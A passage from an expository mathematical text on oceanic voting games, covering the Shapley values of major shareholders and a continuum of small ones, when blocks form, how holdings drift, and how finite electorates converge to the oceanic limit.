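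With two equal rivals, $a_1 = a_2 = \tfrac12$, each major player has a value of 0.25 and the ocean has a value of 0.50. If each major player holds 40% of the vote and the ocean holds 20%, the power ratio (value divided by share of the vote) is 0.625 for each major player and 2.5 for the ocean. A vote in the ocean therefore has four times as much power as a vote held by a major player.

The ocean's value is one half because a small shareholder is decisive in half of the possible arrival orders. If both 40% holders arrive before half of the ocean is present, the later one completes the majority. If both arrive after that point, the earlier one does. If one arrives before and the other after, the first holder's 40% and the oceanic votes reach 50% when half of the ocean is present, so a small shareholder supplies the deciding vote. Because the two holders arrive independently, this last case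 occurs half the time. Rydqvist explained that whenever the two large shareholders disagree, neither can win without votes from the ocean.

The ocean's half of the power does not depend on its size. If two equal rivals have 49% of the votes each, the remaining 2% still has a value of one half and a power ratio of 25, and this ratio grows without limit as the ocean shrinks. This requires the 2% to be spread among very many holders. If one person held all of it, any two of the three shareholders would have a majority, and each would have a value of one third. At 40/40/20, a single holder of the 20% would also have a third of the power, twice as much per vote as the large holders. If two people split that stake equally, as in the finite game $[6; 4, 4, 1, 1]$, they still have twice as much power per vote as the large holders. This multiple approaches four only as the number of small holders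 becomes very large.

A small shift in holdings between two rivals can also change the values sharply. If five percentage points move from one 40% holder to the other, the split becomes 45/35/20 and the larger holder needs only a quarter of the ocean to win. Its value rises from 0.25 to 0.563, while the smaller holder's falls from 0.25 to 0.063 and the ocean's from 0.50 to 0.375.

| Votes in % (player 1 / player 2 / ocean) | $\varphi_1$ | $\varphi_2$ | $\Phi$ | $\varphi_1/w_1$ | $\varphi_2/w_2$ | $\Phi/\alpha$ |
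|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Interior game* | | | | | | |
| 30 / 10 / 60 | 0.417 | 0.083 | 0.500 | 1.39 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 40 / 9 / 51 | 0.646 | 0.038 | 0.316 | 1.61 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 25 / 25 / 50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *Balance of power* | | | | | | |
| 35 / 20 / 45 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.444 | 1.27 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 40 / 30 / 30 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.444 | 1.11 | 0.37 | 1.48 |
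| 45 / 35 / 20 | 0.563 | 0.063 | 0.375 | 1.25 | 0.18 | 1.88 |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 2.50 |

Values and weights both add up to 1, so the average power ratio, weighted by votes, is always 1, and a ratio above 1 for one party means a ratio below 1 for another. In the balance-of-power region, the smaller of two unequal major players is always the loser, with a ratio below the ocean's everywhere. Rydqvist's reason is that the smaller player can hardly win without the larger, while the larger depends on the ocean. Whether the larger player or the ocean has the highest ratio depends on how close the two major players are in size. The ocean can have the highest ratio even when they are not exactly equal, as the 40/30/30 and 45/35/20 rows show. These gaps between ratios also bear on whether small holders would gain by joining or forming a block.

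Real companies have more than two shareholders of some size, but the two-player formulas often come close. Leech (2002), in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, calculated oceanic values for large British companies in the mid-1980s, with the five largest holders as major players. In Securicor, whose two largest stakes were 31.6 and 7.3%, the largest holder's value was 0.451. In Bulgin, with stakes of 31.0 and 22.2%, it was 0.355. If everyone below the second holder counts as part of the ocean, the interior formula gives 0.455 for Securicor and the balance-of-power formula gives 0.353 for Bulgin. So two holders with nearly the same stake differ by about 0.1 in value, and almost all of the difference is due to the size of the second stake. (Leech thought the values too low to describe the real control that such holders have.)

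### Three blocks of a quarter each

When two major players hold 25% each and the ocean holds 50%, a vote has the same power whoever holds it. If a third major player takes 25% and leaves the ocean with 25%, the game becomes $[0.5; 0.25, 0.25, 0.25; 0.25]$. No one has a majority and the ocean is as large as each major player, yet the ocean's value is zero.

Any two of the three 25% players reach the quota together, while one alone needs the entire ocean. The second major player to arrive therefore always completes the majority, unless the whole ocean arrives before it, which has probability zero. Each major player is second with probability $\tfrac13$, so each has a value of $\tfrac13$ and a power ratio of 1.33. When the three disagree, two of them are always on the same side and win without the ocean, whereas two 40% rivals who disagree leave the decision to the ocean.

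Small changes to the 25% weights make little difference. With three blocks of 26%, the ocean's value is still zero, since one block and the whole ocean have only 48% of the votes. With three blocks of 24%, two blocks fall two points short and need a few votes from the ocean. The ocean has 28% of the votes and a value of 0.028, so its power ratio is about 0.1.

In general, the ocean has power only if some set of major players falls short of the quota alone but can reach it with part of the ocean. The probability that this set is the one in the room at the critical moment is easy to calculate, and adding up these probabilities gives $\Phi$ directly. Write $p_S = (q - w(S))/\alpha$ for the fraction of the ocean that the set $S$ needs. The ocean completes the majority for $S$ if, at time $p_S$, the major players in the room are exactly the members of $S$. Therefore

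$$\Phi = \sum_{S:\;0 \le p_S \le 1} p_S^{\,s}\,(1-p_S)^{m-s},$$

where $s$ is the number of members of $S$.

One of Rydqvist's examples, $[0.5; 0.49, 0.20, 0.20, 0.05; 0.06]$, shows that a small ocean can be powerful among four major players too. The 49% holder needs one more point, which is a sixth of the ocean. The other three have 45% together and need five sixths of it. Every other set of major players either wins without the ocean or loses even with all of it. The probability that only the 49% holder has arrived by time $\tfrac16$ is $\tfrac16 \times (\tfrac56)^3$, or 0.096, and the probability that only the other three have arrived by time $\tfrac56$ is the same. The ocean therefore has 0.193 of the power with 6% of the votes, a ratio of 3.22. Its power depends on how close the possible alliances of major players come to the quota, and has little to do with how many major players there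 are.

### The interior formula for any number of major players

Interior games have a closed formula however many major players there are. Milnor and Shapley proved it, and Leonardos and colleagues state it for a quota of one half. In the notation used here it is

$$\varphi_i = \frac{w_i}{\alpha^m} \sum_{S \subseteq M\setminus\{i\}} c_s \prod_{j \in S} w_j \prod_{k \notin S,\,k \ne i} (\alpha - w_k),$$

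with coefficients that start at $c_0 = 1$ and then follow the rule

$$c_s = 1 - s\,c_{s-1}.$$

The condition is the same as for two major players, $w(M) \le q \le \alpha$. The first five coefficients are $c_0 = 1$, $c_1 = 0$, $c_2 = 1$, $c_3 = -2$ and $c_4 = 9$. With two major players, only $c_0$ and $c_1$ appear in the formula, which reduces to $w_1(\alpha - w_2)/\alpha^2$.

Multiplying out the brackets $(\alpha - w_k)$ and collecting terms makes the formula much simpler:

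$$\varphi_i = \frac{w_i}{\alpha} \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{i\}} (-1)^s\, s! \prod_{j \in S} \frac{w_j}{\alpha}.$$

The empty set contributes 1, each single rival contributes $-w_j/\alpha$, each pair contributes twice the product of their two fractions, each triple contributes minus six times the product of its three, and so on. One can derive this version directly in the same way as the formula for two players, by asking how likely each weight $W$ is to be in the room when player $i$ arrives. The density of $W$ is $1/\alpha$ times

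$$\sum_{S \subseteq M\setminus\{i\}} \left(\frac{W - w(S)}{\alpha}\right)^{s} \left(1 - \frac{W - w(S)}{\alpha}\right)^{m-1-s}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are present at the moment when the ocean has supplied the rest of $W$. With one rival, $W$ visibly cancels. With several it also cancels, but seeing this takes an identity that the mathematician Adolf Hurwitz published in 1902. Grinberg (2017), in *Noncommutative Abel-like identities*, restates it and extends it to quantities for which the order of multiplication matters. For ordinary numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$, and with $S$ running over all subsets of $\{1, \dots, n\}$, the identity is

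$$\sum_{S} \Big(X + \sum_{j \in S} Z_j\Big)^{s} \Big(Y - \sum_{j \in S} Z_j\Big)^{n-s} = \sum_{S} s!\,(X+Y)^{n-s} \prod_{j \in S} Z_j.$$

(Grinberg's right-hand side runs over ordered lists of distinct indices. A set with $s$ members has $s!$ orders, which is where the factorial comes from.)

Setting $X = W/\alpha$, $Y = 1 - W/\alpha$ and $Z_j = -w_j/\alpha$ for the $n = m - 1$ rivals of player $i$ turns the left-hand side into the sum in the density. On the right, $W$ appears only in $X + Y$, which equals 1, so the density is constant. Multiplying it by $w_i$, the length of the range in which player $i$ is pivotal, gives the simplified formula. The condition $w(M) \le q \le \alpha$ ensures that every term of the sum is a valid probability throughout this range.

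As a check, take three major players with 20, 15 and 10% of the votes and an ocean of 55%. For the 20% holder,

$$\varphi_1 = \frac{20}{55}\left(1 - \frac{15}{55} - \frac{10}{55} + 2\cdot\frac{15}{55}\cdot\frac{10}{55}\right) = 0.3636 \times 0.6446 = 0.234.$$

The same calculation gives 0.160 for the 15% holder and 0.102 for the 10% holder, leaving 0.503 for the ocean. The ratios of power to votes are 1.17, 1.07 and 1.02 for the major players, from largest to smallest, and 0.92 for the ocean, so none has power far from its share of the votes.

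The bracketed number, 0.6446, is calculated from the weights of the rivals and the ocean, without the 20% holder's own weight. In an interior game, therefore, a major player's weight affects its power per vote only through the weight left for the others. The larger players in this example have more power per vote because each of them faces smaller rivals.

The formula also takes less work than the general one because all sets of the same size share a coefficient and can be grouped. With six major players, it has six terms instead of 32 integrals.

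As with two players, the values do not depend on the quota while the game is interior, which for the three holders and the ocean means any quota from 45 to 55%. This range narrows as the major players' combined share of the votes grows, and it disappears when that share exceeds half. It also excludes the two-thirds majority that many companies require for important changes, unless the major players together have at most a third of the votes. In the 30/10/60 company the range ends at 60%. At a quota of two thirds, the general integral formula gives 0.423 for the 30% holder, 0.090 for the 10% holder and 0.488 for the ocean, compared with 0.417, 0.083 and 0.500 within the range.

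## When small voters gain by merging into a block

When small shareholders agree to vote as a block, they leave the ocean and become a single major player. They gain power if the block's value exceeds the total value its members had in the ocean.

### A very small block

Milnor and Shapley proved that a major player's power ratio approaches the ocean's as the player's weight tends to zero. A tiny block therefore has almost exactly as much power as the same votes would have if they were scattered among small holders.

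Rydqvist illustrates the theorem with blocks of 5%. If the other 95% of the votes are in the ocean, the block's power ratio is 1.05 and the ocean's is 0.997. If there is also a single 25% holder, the ratios are 0.918 and 0.889. If there are instead two rivals with 40% each, the ratios are 3.21 and 1.98. A 5% block is not small in this last case, because each rival needs only ten more points to win and the block can supply half of them.

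The theorem follows from the way weight accumulates in the room. Take a company without the block, whose ocean has weight $\alpha$, and let $\Phi(x)$ be the ocean's value there at quota $x$, which is the probability that the weight in the room passes $x$ on a slope and not in a jump. The slope is $\alpha$, so a newcomer with a uniform arrival time finds a weight of $x$ in the room with probability density $\Phi(x)/\alpha$. A block of weight $s$ is pivotal if it finds a weight between $q-s$ and $q$. Its power ratio is therefore

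$$\frac{\varphi_{\text{block}}}{s} = \frac1s\int_{q-s}^{q} \frac{\Phi(x)}{\alpha}\,dx ,$$

which is the ocean's power ratio in the company without the block, averaged over the quotas from $q-s$ to $q$. As $s$ shrinks, this range of quotas closes in on $q$, and the average approaches the ocean's ratio at $q$ itself. If the block's votes came out of the ocean, $\alpha$ is the ocean that remains, but for a tiny block this hardly differs from the original one.

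A similar result holds well beyond voting. In *Large Games*, Wooders and Zame (1987) proved that in a broad class of large games with side payments, a small syndicate (a group whose members act together) has a Shapley value close to the sum of the values its members would have separately.

### An entrant with new votes

In an interior game, $\Phi(x)$ is the same at every quota in the range, so the average equals the ocean's ratio, however large the block. This is Milnor and Shapley's theorem that if a new major player joins an interior game without taking votes from anyone, and the game stays interior, the entrant's power per vote equals the ocean's power per vote before the entry.

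Suppose a company has 100 votes, of which one holder has 30 and the ocean has 70. The ocean's value is 0.571, or 0.816 per hundred votes. The company then issues ten new votes to one investor, so a majority is now 55 of 110. The investor's value is $\tfrac{10}{70}\left(1-\tfrac{30}{70}\right) = 0.0816$, which is also 0.816 per hundred votes.

Milnor and Shapley concluded that "there is no incentive for a new entity to form", but Leonardos and colleagues quote this passage and dispute it. A new block has the same power per vote that small holders had before it entered. However, the people bringing the new votes could instead enter as separate small voters, enlarging the ocean. In the example, the ocean would then have 80 votes and a value of 0.625, so the ten new votes would be worth 0.078 held separately, compared with 0.082 as a block. Leonardos and colleagues found a similar advantage to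 forming a block when they simulated groups of cryptocurrency miners entering a network with no very large miner.

### When a merger pays

The entrant theorem also applies when existing small holders merge. Their block has the same power per vote as the ocean would have if the block's votes did not exist. As long as the game is interior, merging therefore increases their power if the ocean's power per vote would rise when the ocean shrinks.

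With no major player, it always does. The ocean has all the power whatever its size, so fewer votes mean more power per vote. A block of weight $s$ has a value of $s/(1-s)$, whereas its members had $s$ between them before, and the gain is

$$\frac{s}{1-s} - s = \frac{s^2}{1-s}.$$

For a block of 1% the gain is about 0.0001, and for a block of 10% it is 0.011. The gain is second-order, meaning that it grows with the square of the block's size. The vanishing-player theorem rules out only a first-order gain, which would grow in proportion to size. Small groups therefore have very little incentive to organise, but the incentive grows quickly with the group's size.

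A major player of weight $w$ complicates matters, because a smaller ocean then has less power in total. At a quota of one half, the ocean's value is $1 - w/\alpha$, so its power ratio is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} - \frac{w}{\alpha^2}.$$

The derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is $(2w-\alpha)/\alpha^3$, so shrinking the ocean raises the ratio if $\alpha$ is more than $2w$ and lowers it if $\alpha$ is less. Since $\alpha = 1-w$, the dividing line is $w = \tfrac13$. A small new block gains if the existing major player has less than a third of the votes and loses if that player has more.

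Subtracting the members' old value from the block's new one gives the exact gain in an interior game:

$$\frac{s(1-2w-s)}{(1-w-s)^2} - \frac{s(1-2w)}{(1-w)^2} = \frac{s^2\big[(1-w)(1-3w) - (1-2w)s\big]}{(1-w)^2(1-w-s)^2}.$$

The bracket on the right is negative for every $s$ if $w$ is above one third. If $w$ is below one third, the bracket is positive for small $s$ but can turn negative as the block grows, so the one-third rule holds in general only for small blocks. Against a 30% holder, the bracket turns negative when the block reaches 17.5%.

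| Size of block | No major player | Against a 30% holder | Against a 40% holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.100 → 0.111 | 0.082 → 0.083 | 0.056 → 0.040 |
| 20% | 0.200 → 0.250 | 0.163 → 0.160 | 0.111 → 0.063 |
| 30% | 0.300 → 0.429 | 0.245 → 0.250 | 0.167 → 0.111 |
| 40% | 0.400 → 0.667 | 0.327 → 0.444 | 0.222 → 0.250 |

The table gives the members' total value before and after they merge. Against a 40% holder, merging lowers that value unless the block has at least about 38% of the votes. Against a 30% holder, blocks with between 17.5% and about 28.6% of the votes lose a little by merging, and larger blocks gain. When the two major players together hold more than half the votes, the game is no longer interior, and the balance-of-power formula gives the block's value.

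A merger also affects everyone outside the block. When 10% of the votes unite against a 40% holder, that holder's value falls from 0.667 to 0.640, and the block's members together lose 0.016. Only the small shareholders who stayed out gain, as the value of their half of the votes rises from 0.278 to 0.320. A small shareholder who wants to weaken the 40% holder would therefore prefer that others form the block. Against a 30% holder, the members of a 10% block and the remaining ocean both gain at the large holder's expense.

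Forming a new block is far more attractive when there are two evenly matched rivals. If two large holders have 40% of the votes each and the ocean has 20%, then 5% of the votes have a value of 0.125 in the ocean and 0.160 as a block. The two large holders also gain about 0.022 each, and the remaining small holders lose the sum of all these gains. According to Rydqvist, Milnor and Shapley mapped the second-order gain for every pair of major players and found that a new block is most likely to appear when neither rival has a majority and the two are close in size. Small holders lose value by forming a block when one major player is near a majority.

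### Joining the largest holder

Small shareholders facing a 40% holder do better by joining it than by uniting against it. If those with 10% of the votes join, the combined block has half of the votes and full control, giving it a power of 1. Separately, the large holder had a power of 0.667 and the small shareholders 0.056, a total of 0.722, so the merger creates a joint gain of 0.278. The remaining small shareholders lose the same amount and are left with no power. With a 30% holder, small shareholders with 10% of the votes gain only 0.002 by forming a separate block, but joining the large holder creates a joint gain of 0.156.

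Leonardos and colleagues therefore see only "a semblance of stability" when a large player discourages new blocks. The small players still have a reason to merge with the large player. The value gives a single number for the combined block, so it doesn't determine how the parties would divide the gain.

### Votes that drift towards major players

Milnor and Shapley used the same comparison to suggest how shareholdings might change over time. If a major player takes a small number of votes from the ocean, its value rises at a rate of $\partial\varphi_i/\partial w_i$, its marginal power. Those votes were worth $\Phi/\alpha$ each to the small holders who had them. The difference

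$$u_i = \frac{\partial \varphi_i}{\partial w_i} - \frac{\Phi}{\alpha}$$

measures the incentive to trade. If $u_i$ is positive, a vote is worth more to the major player than to the ocean, so votes should move to the major player. If $u_i$ is negative, they should move back.

At 40/30/30, the 40% holder's marginal power is 2.96 and the ocean's ratio is 1.48. An extra vote is worth twice as much to the largest holder as to a small one, so some price would suit both. The 30% holder's marginal power is only 0.74, half the ocean's ratio, so that holder should sell.

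These figures come from differentiating the two-player formulas. In an interior game with a quota of one half,

$$u_1 = \frac{2w_1(\alpha - 2w_2)}{\alpha^3},$$

so a major player attracts votes as long as its rival has less than half as many votes as the ocean. At 20/10/70 both major players grow. At 30/10/60 the larger one grows and the smaller stands still, and if the larger one passes that point, the smaller one starts to shrink.

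In the balance-of-power region, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ again be the fractions of the ocean that the two players need when the other is absent. Then

$$u_1 = \frac{2a_2(a_2-a_1)}{\alpha}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{2a_1(a_1-a_2)}{\alpha}.$$

The larger player needs the smaller fraction, so it always gains votes, and the smaller player always loses them. The sum of the two rates is $2(a_2-a_1)^2/\alpha$, which is never negative, so the ocean never grows. It keeps its size only if the two players are exactly equal, and this balance is unstable because any difference between them widens.

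Rydqvist reproduces Milnor and Shapley's map of these movements, which has an arrow for each combination of holdings. The arrows are short in the interior region and long in the balance-of-power region, especially where one player is close to a majority. Nearly all of them lead to majority control, and Rydqvist notes that the map predicts this outcome in every company.

### What keeps most companies from ending up there

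Rydqvist gives two reasons why many companies have no majority shareholder. An investor who buys control of one company has less money to put into others, and so bears risks that a varied portfolio would avoid. Even an investor who accepts those risks may be unable to borrow enough to buy a majority stake.

Some companies weaken both limits by separating votes from capital. At Swedish Match in the mid-1980s, 81% of the equity consisted of shares with a thousandth of a vote each. The other 19% had almost all the votes, so an investor could get 1% of the votes by buying about 0.2% of the equity. Chains of companies that own one another have a similar effect.

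Swedish Match was also close to the 40/30/30 example. In early 1983 the Wallenberg interests had 39% of the votes and the investment company Custos had 31%. Months of heavy buying won Wallenberg control of the board and brought its share to 47% by late 1985. The larger holder grew, as the theory predicts, but the smaller one did not shrink, and Custos ended with 33%.

Rydqvist tested whether the ocean's power ratio predicts instability, using 979 yearly observations of companies on the Stockholm Stock Exchange. He reasoned that when a small ocean has a lot of power, a few purchases can transform a major player's position. He counted a company as changing if major holders, old or new, took at least 8% of the votes from the ocean or at least 5% from one another within a limited period. Where the ocean's ratio was 1 or more, 5% from the ocean was enough. Such changes occurred in 4% of the observations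 with a ratio of zero, 15% of those with a ratio between 0 and 1, and 22% of those with a higher ratio.

The lower threshold in the last group biases the test towards the hypothesis, though probably not by much, since raising it to 6% removed only two of the group's 17 changes. A more serious limitation is that Rydqvist excluded cases in which major holders sold large numbers of votes back to the ocean. His test therefore indicates where concentration is most likely, but it cannot show that votes move towards major players on balance.

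### A static value as a forecast

Before turning to these dynamic arguments, Rydqvist warned that "all this theory is static", meaning the theory of values. He thought comparing static positions could still reveal something about how stable a set of holdings is. But a Shapley value describes a position under fixed holdings, and comparing values before and after a trade does not explain who will propose the trade, who will accept it or how others will respond. Small shareholders who expect a struggle for control may refuse to sell at a price that reflects their present power. The forecast is also somewhat circular, because the value is supposed to estimate what a position is worth before any bargaining. If everyone can foresee a profitable merger, the estimate should already include it.

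The arrows are also limited to very small trades. At 40/30/30, the arrow for the major player with 30% points towards selling. But if that player bought 15 points from the ocean, the split would become 40/45/15 and the player's value would rise from 0.111 to 0.444. The gain of 0.333 is 1.5 times the 0.222 those votes were worth to the ocean. Either major player could therefore end up controlling the company, depending on who makes a large purchase first.

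Models in which players choose their groups avoid some of these difficulties. In *Pool Formation in Oceanic Games*, Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues let large and small owners of a cryptocurrency choose which pool to join, and looked for Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by moving alone. Every pool above a certain size earns a reward and divides it by Shapley value. In the equilibria they constructed, each large player shares a pool with small players only, and receives at least its proportional share. A single pool containing everyone is also an equilibrium, so the theory does not predict a single outcome. Many pools can win at once, unlike in a shareholder vote, where only one side can control the company.

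## How well the ocean stands for a large finite electorate

The oceanic formulas assume a continuum of small voters, but real electorates are finite. The resulting error depends on the quota, how small the small voters are, and whose value one wants. The formulas are accurate for major players under weak conditions, but they can be badly wrong for a single small voter.

### The limit theorem

Fix the quota $q$ and the weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$ of the major players, and divide the remaining weight $\alpha$ among $n$ small voters with weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$. Let $\delta$ be the largest small voter's weight. In *Values of Large Games, I*, Shapiro and Shapley proved that as $\delta$ goes to zero, every major player's value converges to the value given by the integral formula. The small voters need not have equal weights.

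A short proof gives every voter, large or small, an independent uniform arrival time. Let $A(p)$ be the total weight of the small voters who have arrived by time $p$. Major player $i$, arriving at time $p$ after exactly the major players in $S$, is pivotal if $w(S) + A(p)$ is below the quota and $w_i$ lifts it to the quota or beyond. The value in the finite game is therefore

$$\varphi_i^{(n)} = \sum_{S \subseteq M\setminus\{i\}} \int_0^1 p^{s}(1-p)^{m-s-1}\; P\big(q - w(S) - w_i \le A(p) < q - w(S)\big)\,dp .$$

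The only difference from the oceanic formula is that $A(p)$ is random, where the ocean supplies exactly $\alpha p$. Its mean is $\alpha p$, and its variance is

$$p(1-p)\sum_k a_k^2 \;\le\; \tfrac14\,\alpha\,\delta ,$$

a bound that Neyman uses for smooth games as well. As $\delta$ shrinks, so does the variance, and $A(p)$ settles on its mean. The probability in the integral then tends to 1 if $p$ lies inside the window of arrival times in which player $i$ is pivotal, and to 0 if $p$ lies outside. Only at the two ends of the window does it do anything else, and two points contribute nothing to an integral.

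With 700 small voters who each have 0.1% of the votes, the standard deviation of $A(p)$ is at most 1.3 percentage points, so the ends of the window are blurred by about that much. For a single major player, the variance bound and a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality together show that the error is at most about $1.6\sqrt{\delta/\alpha}$, which is 0.06 for the 700 voters. The actual error is much smaller, because the blur at each end adds nearly as much to the major player's value as it takes away.

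### How fast the major players' values converge

When the small voters are equal, one can calculate the error exactly. The 30% holder's value falls short of its limit of 3/7 by 0.054 with 7 small voters, 0.0060 with 70 and 0.0006 with 700, so multiplying the number of small voters by ten cuts the error to about a tenth.

Suppose one major player of weight $w$ faces $n$ equal small voters in an interior game. The major player weighs as much as $wn/\alpha$ of them, and it is pivotal in that many of the $n+1$ possible positions, rounded up or down to a whole number. The error is therefore always below $2/(n+1)$.

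The rounding explains why values do not always approach the limit from one side. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculated the Shapley–Shubik index of a voter with 20% of the votes when the threshold is 50%, a case where the limit is 25%. With 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 equal small voters, the index is 25.5, 24.8, 24.5, 24.9, 25.1 and 24.9%. When there are 50 small voters, the large one has as many votes as 12.5 of them and is pivotal in 13 positions out of 51. When there are 150, it has as many votes as 37.5 of them but is pivotal in only 37 positions out of 151.

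Two equal rivals make it clearer what "small" has to mean. Give each of them 40% of the votes, divide the other 20% among an even number $n$ of equal voters, and let a majority be anything above half. Counting the orders gives each rival a value of

$$\frac{n+2}{4(n+1)},$$

which is 1/3 for two small voters, 0.262 for 20 and 0.251 for 200, against an oceanic value of 0.25. The same formula holds if the rivals have 49% each and the small voters share 2%. Twenty small voters then have only 0.1% of the votes each instead of 1%, but the error is exactly as large. So a small voter has to be small compared with the ocean. Being small compared with the whole electorate is not enough.

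For some companies the oceanic model is exact. *Approximating power by weights* (Kurz, 2018) describes one in which three shareholders hold 35, 34 and 17% and the other 14% is widely spread. As in the company with three blocks of 26%, the small shareholders can never decide a vote, so each large holder has a third of the power however the 14% is divided.

### How the small voters share the ocean's power

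Shapiro and Shapley's theorem gives the ocean's total value by subtraction, but not how the small voters share it. If they all have the same weight, they share it equally by symmetry. If some have three votes and others have one, it is not obvious that a voter with three votes has three times as much power as a voter with one.

In 1981 Neyman proved that this is nearly true of groups when there are no major players. For every margin of error $\varepsilon$ there is a number $K$ such that, in any weighted majority game with total weight 1 and largest weight $\delta$,

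$$K\delta < q < 1 - K\delta \quad\text{implies}\quad \Big|\sum_{i \in S}\varphi_i - w(S)\Big| < \varepsilon \ \text{ for every coalition } S.$$

The same $K$ works for every number of voters and every distribution of weights. (Neyman later extended the convergence to voting games with major players, where a group with a tenth of the ocean's votes gets a tenth of the ocean's value.)

The ocean is a good approximation only if the quota is not too close to 0 or 1. In a very large electorate where half of the voters have three votes each and half have one, the three-vote voters have three quarters of the votes. But if a single vote is enough to win, the first voter to arrive is pivotal, so the three-vote voters have only half of the power. At quotas of two, three, four, five and six votes, their share of the power is 0.75, 0.875, 0.69, 0.72 and 0.80. From ten votes on, it stays within 0.01 of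 0.75 until the quota nears the total number of votes. There, reversing the order of arrival gives the same series, starting from 0.5 at unanimity.

These figures come from asking which voter carries a running total past a fixed level. Renewal theory, a branch of probability, studies that question for independent random steps. Close to the start, the total can take only a few values, and the answer depends on the exact level. Further on, the starting point no longer matters, and a voter's probability of carrying the total past the level is proportional to the voter's weight. Neyman's proof needed a version of the theory for steps that are not independent, because each voter arrives only once. *Shapley Values in Weighted Voting Games with Random Weights* (Filmus, Oren and Soundararajan, 2016) also uses renewal theory to find the expected Shapley values of the heaviest and lightest voters when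 the weights are drawn at random.

An electorate can also have infinitely many voters and no ocean. For example, the weights could be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so that every voter has positive weight. The running total then rises only in jumps, but there are infinitely many of them in any interval of time. It might seem possible for the total to reach the quota through ever smaller jumps, in which case no voter would be pivotal and some of the power would go to nobody.

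Berbee proved in 1981 that the running total of the players' weights almost surely never equals a given quota. Neyman concludes that each player has a definite value, that these values add up to 1, and that any finite game with many players and nearly the same weights and quota has nearly the same values.

The limits need not resemble the weights, since the largest voters do not shrink. At a quota of 5/8, for example, the first voter wins with either the second or the third, and the others matter only if they all arrive before both the second and the third, which has probability zero. The first three values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the remaining voters have no power even though they hold an eighth of the votes.

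### When one voter's power does not follow its votes

Neyman's theorem limits the error for whole groups. A single voter's value is so small that it can be wrong by 100% without changing any sum much.

Kurz illustrates this with an electorate in which one voter has a single vote and everybody else has two. If the quota is even, the single vote never matters, because the other voters in a coalition always have an even total and so can't fall short by exactly one. If the quota is odd, they can fall short by one, and the voter with one vote can do everything that a voter with two can. With 101 two-vote voters, a majority is 102 of 203 votes, and the one-vote voter has no power. With 100 two-vote voters, a majority is 101 of 201, and the one-vote voter has as much power as anyone else and about twice as much per vote. The one-vote voter's power continues to alternate in this way however many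 two-vote voters are added.

This has happened in practice, though in a much smaller body. As Petróczy recalls, Luxembourg had one vote in the Council of what is now the European Union from 1958 to 1972 but no influence on any result. The other five members had four or two votes each, and the quota was 12.

The example also refutes the simplest version of an older claim. In 1952 Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist who also worked on voting, argued that if the quota is half of the votes, the ratio between two voters' powers approaches the ratio between their weights as the electorate grows. He only outlined an argument, and he measured power by what was later called the Banzhaf index. Lindner and Machover (2003), in *L S Penrose's limit theorem*, named the claim, gave a counterexample of the odd-and-even kind, and asked when the claim holds.

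For the Shapley–Shubik index they proved it at any fixed quota under two conditions. The largest voter's share of the votes must go to zero, and the voters of each weight must together keep a fixed share of the total. The proof follows quickly from Neyman's theorem, because voters of equal weight have equal values and so split any error in their group's value equally. Kurz shows that if the absolute errors of all voters add up to $\varepsilon$ and the voters of one weight together have a share $\beta$ of the votes, then each of those voters has a power ratio within $\varepsilon/(2\beta)$ of 1. With a total error of 0.01, the ratio is between 0.95 and 1.05 for voters whose group has a tenth of the votes, but for a lone voter with a thousandth of the votes the bound only places it between 0 and 6.

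The Banzhaf index approaches the weights less reliably. Lindner and Machover proved Penrose's claim for it at a quota of one half, when the weights are whole numbers from a finite list and those that keep recurring have no common factor. Lindner and Owen (2007), in *Cases where the Penrose limit theorem does not hold*, found counterexamples at other quotas. *A note on limit results for the Penrose-Banzhaf index* (Kurz, 2018) gives one with equal numbers of voters holding one vote and two votes. It also shows that, even at a quota of one half, the index can fail to approach the weights if the largest weight grows without bound relative to the smallest.

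Still, the failures look exceptional. Lindner and Machover calculated both indices for the voting rule that the Treaty of Nice prescribed for an EU Council of 27 members. Even with only 27 voters, every member's Shapley–Shubik index was within 5% of its share of the votes. They conjectured that if the weights and the quota are drawn at random, Penrose's claim holds with probability 1. In further support, Jelnov and Tauman showed in 2014 that if all divisions of the votes are equally likely, the ratio of a voter's expected Shapley–Shubik power to its weight quickly approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

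### Bounds on the error

Neyman's theorem guarantees that a suitable $K$ exists, but to use it for a particular electorate one needs a number. Kurz points out that the dependence of $K$ on $\varepsilon$ is buried in the technical lemmas of the proof. He conjectured an explicit bound for the Shapley–Shubik index,

$$\sum_i |\varphi_i - w_i| \;\le\; \frac{5\,\delta}{\min\{q,\,1-q\}},$$

where $\delta$ is again the largest weight. The worst case he found has one voter who can win alone, while the others can win without that voter only if all of them join together. He checked the games with up to nine voters by computer, using the smallest whole-number weights that describe each one. There are 993,061,482 such games with exactly nine voters. This is good evidence for small games, but the conjecture matters most for large ones, which no computer can list.

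If the bound is right, an electorate in which nobody has more than 0.1% of the votes has a total error of at most 0.01 at a quota of 50%. Since the gains and losses balance, no group's value then differs from its weight by more than half a percentage point. This limit rises to 2.5 points at a quota of 90% and to 25 points at 99%.

No power index allows a much better bound of this kind. A voting game usually has many sets of weights, and an index that gives one answer per game can't be close to all of them. Kurz used this to prove that every game has some set of weights from which a given index differs by at least the smaller of 1/5 and a tenth of $\delta/\min\{q, 1-q\}$. Some voting rules have no exact weights at all, but Einy and Haimanko (2026) proved in *Large player classes and approximately weighted voting* that certain of these rules come close to having them when there are many voters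 of every type.

These bounds are no use if there is a major player. With $\delta = 0.3$ and a quota of one half, Kurz's limit is 3, but two distributions of power can never differ by more than 2. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2021) gives a bound that is still useful. If every small voter has one vote, the large voters' combined Shapley–Shubik value is at most twice their combined share of the votes, whatever the quota and however few voters there are. A single large voter with 30% of the votes can therefore never have more than 60% of the power. There is no similar minimum, because a large voter's power per vote can be arbitrarily low when the quota is near unanimity.

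### How small, and at which quotas

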